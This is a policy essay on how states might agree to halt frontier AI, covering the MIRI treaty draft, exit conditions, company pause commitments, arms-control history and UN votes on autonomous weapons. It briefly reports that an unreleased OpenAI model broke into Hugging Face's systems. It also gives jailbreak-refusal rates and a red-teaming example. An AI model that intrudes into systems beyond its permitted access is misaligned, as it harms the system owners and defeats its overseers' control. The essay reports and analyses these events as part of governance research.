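Other governments have little reason to trust a developer's claim that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, has also been able to request a public or private review. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the Trust's approval. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers can embarrass the company but have no power to stop it, and a review on these terms would do little to reassure Beijing.

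Scher and colleagues would instead put inspectors inside data centres, where they could examine training code and data but could not take storage devices away. The United States and China would also each gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to trust a shared laboratory. Other states would mostly have to rely on what the two rivals told them, unless they had their own evaluators, perhaps through the oversight body that middle powers have proposed.

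### Ordering the halt

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the decision rests largely on the argument that rivals' models would pose the risk anyway.

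A government can force companies on its own territory to stop, but an international body would have to rely on the frontrunner's government to enforce an order against companies there. That government would probably want a veto, which was also the issue that divided Washington and Moscow over the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946.

Finke hopes for a technical remedy that other researchers have proposed, in which the parties jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. A simpler remedy is for development to stop at agreed checkpoints unless the parties agree to continue. The frontrunner would then need its rivals' agreement to go on, whereas under an ordinary trigger the rivals need the frontrunner's cooperation to stop it. A trigger with many such checkpoints would be hard to distinguish from a ban.

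### Shared control in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to divide control between the two leading states. All four of its lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades. Because they think capability is too hard to predict, they limit the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

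- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, they must report the run in advance, open the code and data to inspection, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, the draft forbids training, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The upper limit is below the computation used to train models that already exist, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. To make the limits enforceable, the draft would allow clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

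Counting operations is easier than judging capability, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in two years' time would match one that uses nine times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. It relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research.

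An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council can invite other states to join its debates and can admit new members.

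The draft also contains a capability trigger. If monitoring of a permitted training run finds worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause. However, either power can veto the start of a run, and the draft, read literally, extends that veto to pause orders, so Washington could cancel a pause on an American run.

The two states would hold equal vetoes but start from different positions. American companies can now train models without anyone's permission, but under the draft Beijing could refuse any sizeable run in the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". China would accept the same limits but gain a say over frontier development that its own companies' progress has not given it. If control is what makes a rule acceptable, this one should appeal more to Beijing than to Washington. Scher and colleagues judged that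 neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### Who decides when a prohibition ends

A prohibition can start without a test for danger, but somebody has to test whether AI is safe before the prohibition ends. MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years (alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Changing the limits requires consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could keep them in place indefinitely.

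Finke examines the exit from a similar agreement, a cap on training computation signed by the NATO states and China. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition. His three main candidates are proof that the world is better prepared, for example as judged by a council of experts; a fixed term; and a right to withdraw. He grades each by how well it tracks the real risk, how easily the parties can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent:

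| Condition | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Leaves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

Finke gives most weight to tracking the risk, followed by sovereignty.

The experts would need a precise question. Finke suggests asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction over, say, 25 years, with the agreement in force and without it. They could instead judge whether developers had solved a list of technical problems or could pass a safety test. But safety tests can be misleading. In Finke's example, a group of paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five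 days. The experts would also depend on the frontrunner for much of their evidence, because its companies have the most advanced systems to study.

A fixed term needs no experts, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expect it to lapse can spend the last months preparing to develop AI rapidly once it does, and the state with the most computing power would probably advance fastest.

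Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because of states that never signed. He imagines an outsider, until then far behind, that buys enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would then be free to resume training by the time the outsider could start. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI.

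His reasoning is about how signatories stay ahead of outsiders, but the notice period also affects the signatories' positions relative to each other. If the United States gave notice while it was seven months ahead, China would have only four months to prepare for the race to resume. A longer notice period would better protect the state that is behind.

Finke also argues that when the gap is large, the parties can choose a condition that tracks the risk more closely, even if it is harder to verify and has less precedent, as long as the leading state mainly wants to reduce the risk. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a leader far ahead can accept a slow or disputed judgement, while one with a close rival wants a rule it can check at once. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner with a wide lead could better tolerate cheating.

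Finke's recommended agreement ends after five years. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap, which the parties must approve. If they can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state that wants to resume development can therefore let the agreement end by refusing both the conditions and the extension. The MIRI draft favours a state that wants the limits to continue, because that state can block any change. A frontrunner that is confident of winning should prefer Finke's arrangement, and a laggard that needs time to catch up should prefer MIRI's.

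### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

Companies have run capability triggers at the frontier, but governments never have. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.

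OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The company initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

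OpenAI did not break its own rules by doing this. At the Critical level, its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as at release, but it does not require a halt. The safeguards had drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

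It is unclear how much of the slowdown the trigger caused, because OpenAI links the two-week pause to a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Critical finding seems to have led to stricter controls and delayed some of the work on Astra.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitors are meant to catch what the model lets through. Another government might still think a failure rate of 8.5 percent is too high for a model that can break into well-protected systems unaided, but it would have had no say in that decision or in what the next threshold will be. OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that its models are reaching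 the upper thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's lead clause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a capability trigger that committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

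The policy confirms the report, but it keeps a duty to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that cross the threshold for automated research. First, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

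Anthropic said explicitly in April that it remains free to pause at other times, and in the July version of its policy it promises to "strongly consider" pausing when its models' safety requires it. That promise is weaker than the old one. But an Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

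This history fits poorly with claim 2. Anthropic had complete control of its old trigger: it chose the thresholds, ran the tests and would have ordered the halt. It still gave up the commitment because the trigger did not bind its rivals. Control may help make a trigger acceptable, but it wasn't enough for Anthropic. The new clause is closer to what the formal models predict for a leader, which can wait while it is well ahead.

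### How far companies can stand in for states

Other leading companies also make their restraint depend on their rivals. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

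OpenAI's August pause shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident. There is much less evidence about trailing companies. The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no safety framework by November 2025, so outsiders had no threshold to hold them to. The reason could be a wish to catch up or a lack of pressure at home.

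Companies can do part of a state's work. They have the models and the testers, and they can stop a training run within days, while a treaty would take years to negotiate. But they can't inspect foreign competitors or impose rules on domestic ones. Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties rather than Anthropic or its rivals would decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is adequate.

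A company's refusal to pause is also poor evidence of what its government would accept, because companies are in a tighter race. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as with Chinese developers, so it can lose its lead while the American lead over China stays the same. A government halt on all American developers would preserve their relative positions, and the country would lose only its lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The US government could use those months for safety work, whereas an American company pausing alone could not be sure of doing so.

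## What leading and trailing states did in earlier arms talks

Governments have often bargained over dangerous technologies while one of them was ahead. The closest precedent for AI is the dispute over atomic energy that began in 1946. One state had a clear lead, the technology had both civilian and military uses, and the leader and its main rival proposed competing plans for controlling it within a week of each other. The later cases mostly concern weapons with little civilian value, which were easier to give up.

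### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counter-proposal

In 1946 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, but its experts did not expect that to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science, estimated in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that only an international agreement could protect the country from the arms race that would follow. The press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* records that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the UN, also said the secret would inevitably spread to many countries. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

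Bernard Baruch presented the American offer to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once this system was working and the parties had agreed on punishments for violators.

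Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. In *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, Gromyko (1946) asked all states to ban atomic weapons immediately and to destroy existing ones, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention taking effect. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators, and a committee would study how to check that states complied. Both plans ended in a prohibition, but they differed over whether the United States would disarm first or last.

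### The quarrel over sequence

Wu (1972) traces the American insistence on stages to a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. Vannevar Bush told the committee that the United States had sent most of its troops home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. He argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would make the Soviet Union the stronger power. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of good faith. If other states failed it, the process would stop and the United States would keep its lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted detailed stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

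The committee's technical advisers accepted that the change had to come in steps, but thought it was bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the report. They added a section on stages because they expected someone else to write it if they refused.

The first step was a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium, so foreign surveyors would have entered the Soviet Union while American factories could still be making bombs. Acheson accepted in his covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but he did not say which, and Baruch gave no date either. To reassure American readers, the report added that all the working plants would be in the United States if the arrangement broke down partway through.

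At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947) in February 1947, Gromyko argued that the American plan put off the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, because states would first have to design and build a vast system of control. He wanted them to ban the weapons at once and keep working on the controls. They had already prohibited gas and germ warfare, and he saw no reason why they couldn't do the same for the bomb. He also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, which he thought no country could keep for ever.

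According to the press report *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered the comparison with gas by listing earlier bans that had failed. He also pointed out that the major powers had all continued to research gas and bacteria after thirty countries signed the 1925 protocol.

The leader would have to stop once international control was working, so, as with a capability trigger, much depended on who decided when that condition was met. The Commission's first report gave that decision to the Commission itself, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Ten of the Commission's twelve members had just voted for the American plan. This fits claim 2, that frontrunners accept conditional limits when they expect to control them.

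### The quarrel over inspection

Baruch thought that international ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If the international authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands would be a clear warning. The authority's staff would need free access to every country. The Commission's later reports added aerial and ground surveys, and rules on when inspectors would need a warrant to look for hidden sites.

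Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a state's internal affairs. According to the press report *Atomic Energy Control*, he said in July 1946 that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only guarantee was cooperation among nations. Some Soviet officials knew this position was weak, and it later changed, according to cables from Stalin's files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October the scientist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

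A US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *international control*, finds that neither side showed any inclination to change its position in the six months after the opening speeches. That seems slightly unfair to the Soviet side, given the cables. In June 1947 Moscow formally offered periodic inspections of declared plants, checks of their stocks and records, and special inspections where a violation was suspected. The inspectors could recommend punishment to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it.

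Most of the Commission still considered the Soviet offer inadequate. It included no permanently stationed inspectors in any country, and the majority thought it "virtually ignored" hidden plants. By this time both sides accepted some inspection and were arguing about how much, but they never agreed.

### The quarrel over the veto

Punishment was central to Baruch's plan. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties, including those against itself. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". One of his reasons was that once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

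Gromyko replied that the Security Council rested on unanimity among the great powers and that Baruch's exception would violate the Charter. By December he accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, but not that the Council could punish a great power without its consent. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the Commission adopted its report on 30 December. Disputes over ownership, inspection and sequence were still unresolved when the Commission declared a stalemate in May 1948, although Kihss, who covered the December meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, had called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement.

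A veto is most valuable to a state that expects to lose the vote. In 1946 Washington usually won, which helps explain why the leader wanted to give up a veto and the follower wanted to keep it, a result that may seem at odds with claim 2. The United States would have had much more reason to insist on a veto in a body where it expected to be outvoted, or in a council of two such as the one in the MIRI draft.

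### What Moscow, Washington and the other states wanted

Archival evidence makes the Soviet proposal much weaker support for claim 3, that laggards prefer prohibitions, than it first appears. A state risks very little by proposing a ban it expects its rival to refuse. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Gromyko called for a ban. The Wilson Center account suggests that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the American plan and offer a reasoned alternative. Some forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

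The motive in claim 4, freezing the gap, doesn't fit the Soviet proposal either. The Soviet convention would have erased the gap in weapons by destroying the American arsenal within three months, before anyone had set up a way to check on the secret Soviet programme. Molotov instead accused the Americans of trying to preserve a gap, with some justification. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have abandoned its bomb project before building anything, while American scientists would have kept what they had learned from building theirs.

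Washington's sincerity is harder to judge. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Harry Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch had also promised the Senate that without safeguards there would be no treaty and no disclosure of secrets. Both men were setting conditions for a ban rather than refusing one, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, so nobody learned whether the Senate would have ratified it or whether an American president would have destroyed the last bomb.

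The other members of the Commission could choose between the two designs, so their votes provide evidence that is rare in the history of arms control. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for the American plan, as did Britain, France and China. In 1948 the General Assembly approved it by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. According to claim 3, states without the technology should have preferred the immediate ban. Many of these governments depended on American money or protection, which probably influenced their votes, but they also had van Kleffens's reason for distrusting a ban without inspectors.

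### Fixed ratios at sea

The leading naval powers had accepted limits much more readily in 1922. Britain then had the largest fleet, and the United States was building fast enough to overtake it. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty large warships, half of them still under construction. He also named the British and Japanese ships that he wanted scrapped in return. The Washington Naval Treaty capped each signatory's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

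| State | Capital ships, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The five powers also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but it hardly needed them, because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

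In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain gave up its naval superiority for parity, and the United States gave up a fleet that would have been the world's largest. This counts against the idea that leading states resist limits, though less than it first appears. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ships, so Secretary of State Hughes was partly giving up ships that might never have been built. The treaty also limited a weapon without banning it, and its ratios suited the two strongest navies.

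The ratio held Japan back. Its delegates asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60, after Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew how much the delegates could concede. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. By then the powers had put much of their effort into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

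### A frontrunner that disarmed alone

Biological weapons are the clearest case against claim 1. In November 1969, when the United States had one of the world's most advanced programmes, President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and prohibited the whole class of weapons.

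Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, however. The United States already had a nuclear deterrent, and his advisers doubted that germs, which are unpredictable on a battlefield, added much to it. Biological weapons are also far cheaper than nuclear ones, so an American programme that proved their worth could have encouraged poorer states to acquire them. A leading state that cares about its power relative to others has good reason to ban a weapon that would help weaker states more than itself. The same reasoning might lead the United States to restrict AI that helps amateurs make pathogens, but it is much less likely to apply to AI that promises the leader large economic or military benefits.

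The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it was far larger than the one Nixon had closed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the violation in 1992. The trailing state had accepted a prohibition and used it to overtake the leader, the outcome Acheson's committee had feared in 1946.

### Rules that kept the nuclear order in place

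In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, leading states promoted a rule that mostly binds others. The United States and the Soviet Union, both nuclear powers, drafted much of it together. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and requires all other members to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

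Almost every state eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including many that could have built a bomb. Finke argues that they accepted intrusive inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster. American protection for Germany and Japan also mattered, as did access to civilian nuclear technology, the kind of benefit that Stafford and Trager use their model to recommend leading states offer. A state that was behind in the nuclear race could accept staying behind permanently if it got enough in exchange.

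India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argued that the treaty discriminated between states that had the bomb and states that did not, because the second group took on firm duties while the first made only a vague promise. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. France and China also stayed out until 1992, although the treaty recognised them as nuclear powers.

India's position on a nuclear test ban changed after it became able to build weapons. In 1954, when India had no weapons programme, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to all nuclear tests. By 1996 India had tested once and could build weapons, and it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its government objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and let the established nuclear powers keep improving their arsenals through computer simulations and laboratory experiments.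 Those powers could do so because they had data from decades of tests, including more than a thousand by the United States.

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so its supporters took it to the General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3. India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998. It had favoured a freeze when it had nothing to give up, but opposed one that would have made its inferiority permanent. This contradicts claim 4 as a general rule about trailing states, but it makes sense if a state's attitude depends on whether it expects to catch up.

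China had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests, far fewer than the United States, yet it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after completing a final series. President Bill Clinton also signed, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, although it would have preserved a large American advantage. Opponents doubted that monitors could catch other countries cheating and that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests. A state's position in an arms race therefore does not reliably predict what its legislature will ratify.

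### A ban without the states that have the weapon

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty, which took effect in 2021. The treaty addresses the 1946 dispute by allowing a nuclear-armed state to join first and destroy its weapons afterwards on an agreed timetable.

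The position hypothesis concerns a state's place in a race, and that doesn't explain this pattern well, even though states with nuclear weapons mostly opposed a ban and states without them mostly supported one. In the UN committee vote of October 2016 that led to the negotiations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, although all three were far behind the leaders and could have gained from universal disarmament. North Korea voted in favour and continued testing. Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia had no nuclear weapons but still voted against, presumably because they relied on American ones.

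A state's alliances and whether it had the weapon predict its votes in these arms talks better than its rank does. This suggests that a middle power's view of an AI ban could depend on whether it expects to share in the benefits of American or Chinese systems.

### What comparative research finds

In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main reason states hardly ever agree to limits, even though they could avoid the cost of arming by doing so. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side complies, but what inspectors see could also help a rival plan an attack. If no level of monitoring both exposes cheating and protects military secrets, the states will continue to arm even when both would prefer a limit.

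Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these contests account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Relative power is not the main variable in their theory, but it can still matter, since a weaker state may have more to fear from showing a stronger one where its weapons are. That could help explain why Moscow resisted giving inspectors free access in 1946, which would have revealed how far behind it was.

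Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply similar reasoning to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical and spread across the economy, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to monitor because it has fewer uses and its infrastructure is visible. They suggest that leading states and companies should instead form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

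Their argument applies less directly to a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors would look for very large training runs rather than military uses, and data centres on that scale are easier to find. The inspectors would still have to examine valuable code, and a cartel of the leaders would let the states and companies that are ahead design the rules.

Rivals have agreed on arms limits even when they were unequal. The 1922 naval treaty set unequal fleet limits, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is more unequal still. The United States and the Soviet Union, however, signed their first limits on strategic nuclear forces in May 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Equality may make it easier to agree on equal limits, but unequal states have needed some other inducement, such as the guarantee Japan received about Pacific bases or the civilian nuclear technology promised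 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These cases also carry a risk of selection bias. Someone who wanted to confirm the position hypothesis could choose 1946 and 2017, while a sceptic could choose 1969 and 1996. Most of the cases are nuclear and involve the same few governments, so they are not independent tests. People can also choose a measure of who led that suits their conclusion. In 1922, Britain was ahead if one counts ships afloat, but the United States was ahead if one counts ships on order.

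A fairer test would list every serious attempt to limit a military technology, including those that failed, and record each state's rank in that technology before looking at what the state proposed. Studies of signed treaties aren't enough for this because they leave out the failed attempts. The 86 agreements behind Finke's figures on notice periods, for example, show how states write agreements they have decided to make, but not how often a leading or trailing state prevented one.

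## How states voted on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a human approving the strike. A remotely flown drone doesn't count if its operator decides what to hit, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States have voted on these weapons at the United Nations every year since 2023. No other part of AI has a comparable series of votes on binding limits, so these votes are the best test of whether strong states oppose limits and weak ones support them.

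### Four years of votes

The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice, first in its First Committee, which includes every member state, and then in full session some weeks later. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons have gradually asked for more. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report on states' views. In 2024 it set up informal talks in New York, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In 2025 it asked for a draft "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations outright.

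The table gives the First Committee's vote totals and the positions of six states with nuclear weapons. "Not against" means that a state voted yes, abstained or was absent.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 164 | 161 | 156 | 163 |
| Votes against | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| United States | for | not against | against | against |
| China | abstained | not against | abstained | not against |
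| Russia | against | against | against | against |
| India | against | not against | for | not against |
| Israel | abstained | not against | against | against |
| North Korea | abstained | against | against | against |

In the First Committee in 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The eight abstainers were China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In the full Assembly in 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. In 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to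 rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

The totals depend partly on which states are present. In 2023 the yes vote fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the full Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that in 2024 it rose from 161 to 166 because five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. A ten-vote difference between two years therefore proves very little, and the states that changed sides are more informative.

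### Who changed sides

The American switch is the most important. In 2023 the US delegate supported the resolution but warned that her government didn't want a second set of talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which experts were already meeting in Geneva. The United States didn't vote against the 2024 resolution, even though it created talks outside the CCW. It did vote against the 2025 resolution, even though that one was milder on this point. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the resolution "stops short of mandating further informal consultations".

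The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs in 2025, and the United States supported seven of them, including the one affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, according to the UN's voting lists. It opposed the other four and the text as a whole. The text's mention of future negotiations may have contributed to this opposition, but the presidency had also changed hands in January. In September Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States led in AI under both presidents, so its lead can't explain why it changed its vote.

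India moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 it argued that the resolution duplicated the work in Geneva, and it was the only state to vote against the paragraph on international law. In 2025 it voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on that paragraph and on two that ask for action. Between the two votes, in May 2025, India fought a short war with Pakistan, whose defence minister called it the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. India did not become militarily weaker between 2023 and 2025, so a simple link between capability and opposition doesn't explain its change either.

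India's vote may also make it look more supportive of a treaty than it is, because a government can vote for a resolution in New York while holding up the talks that would give it effect. In December 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that had repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations in Geneva.

Several smaller states also changed their votes. Argentina voted for the 2023 resolution and told the committee it had co-sponsored a proposal for a binding treaty, but it abstained in 2025, after electing a new president. Poland also went from yes to abstention, while Mali and Niger went from no to yes. None of these four became or stopped being a major AI developer between the two votes.

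China voted almost the same way in 2023 and 2025. It abstained on the 2023 resolution and on all but one of the paragraphs put to a separate vote. In 2025 it abstained on the whole text and on all eleven paragraphs.

### The talks in Geneva

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and treaty supporters want another on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal.

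In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Computer Weekly. That November, the CCW parties agreed only to have their expert group draw up "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

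Support for negotiations grew while the group worked. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to start negotiations. By the group's last session a year later, 76 states supported them, including 70 CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

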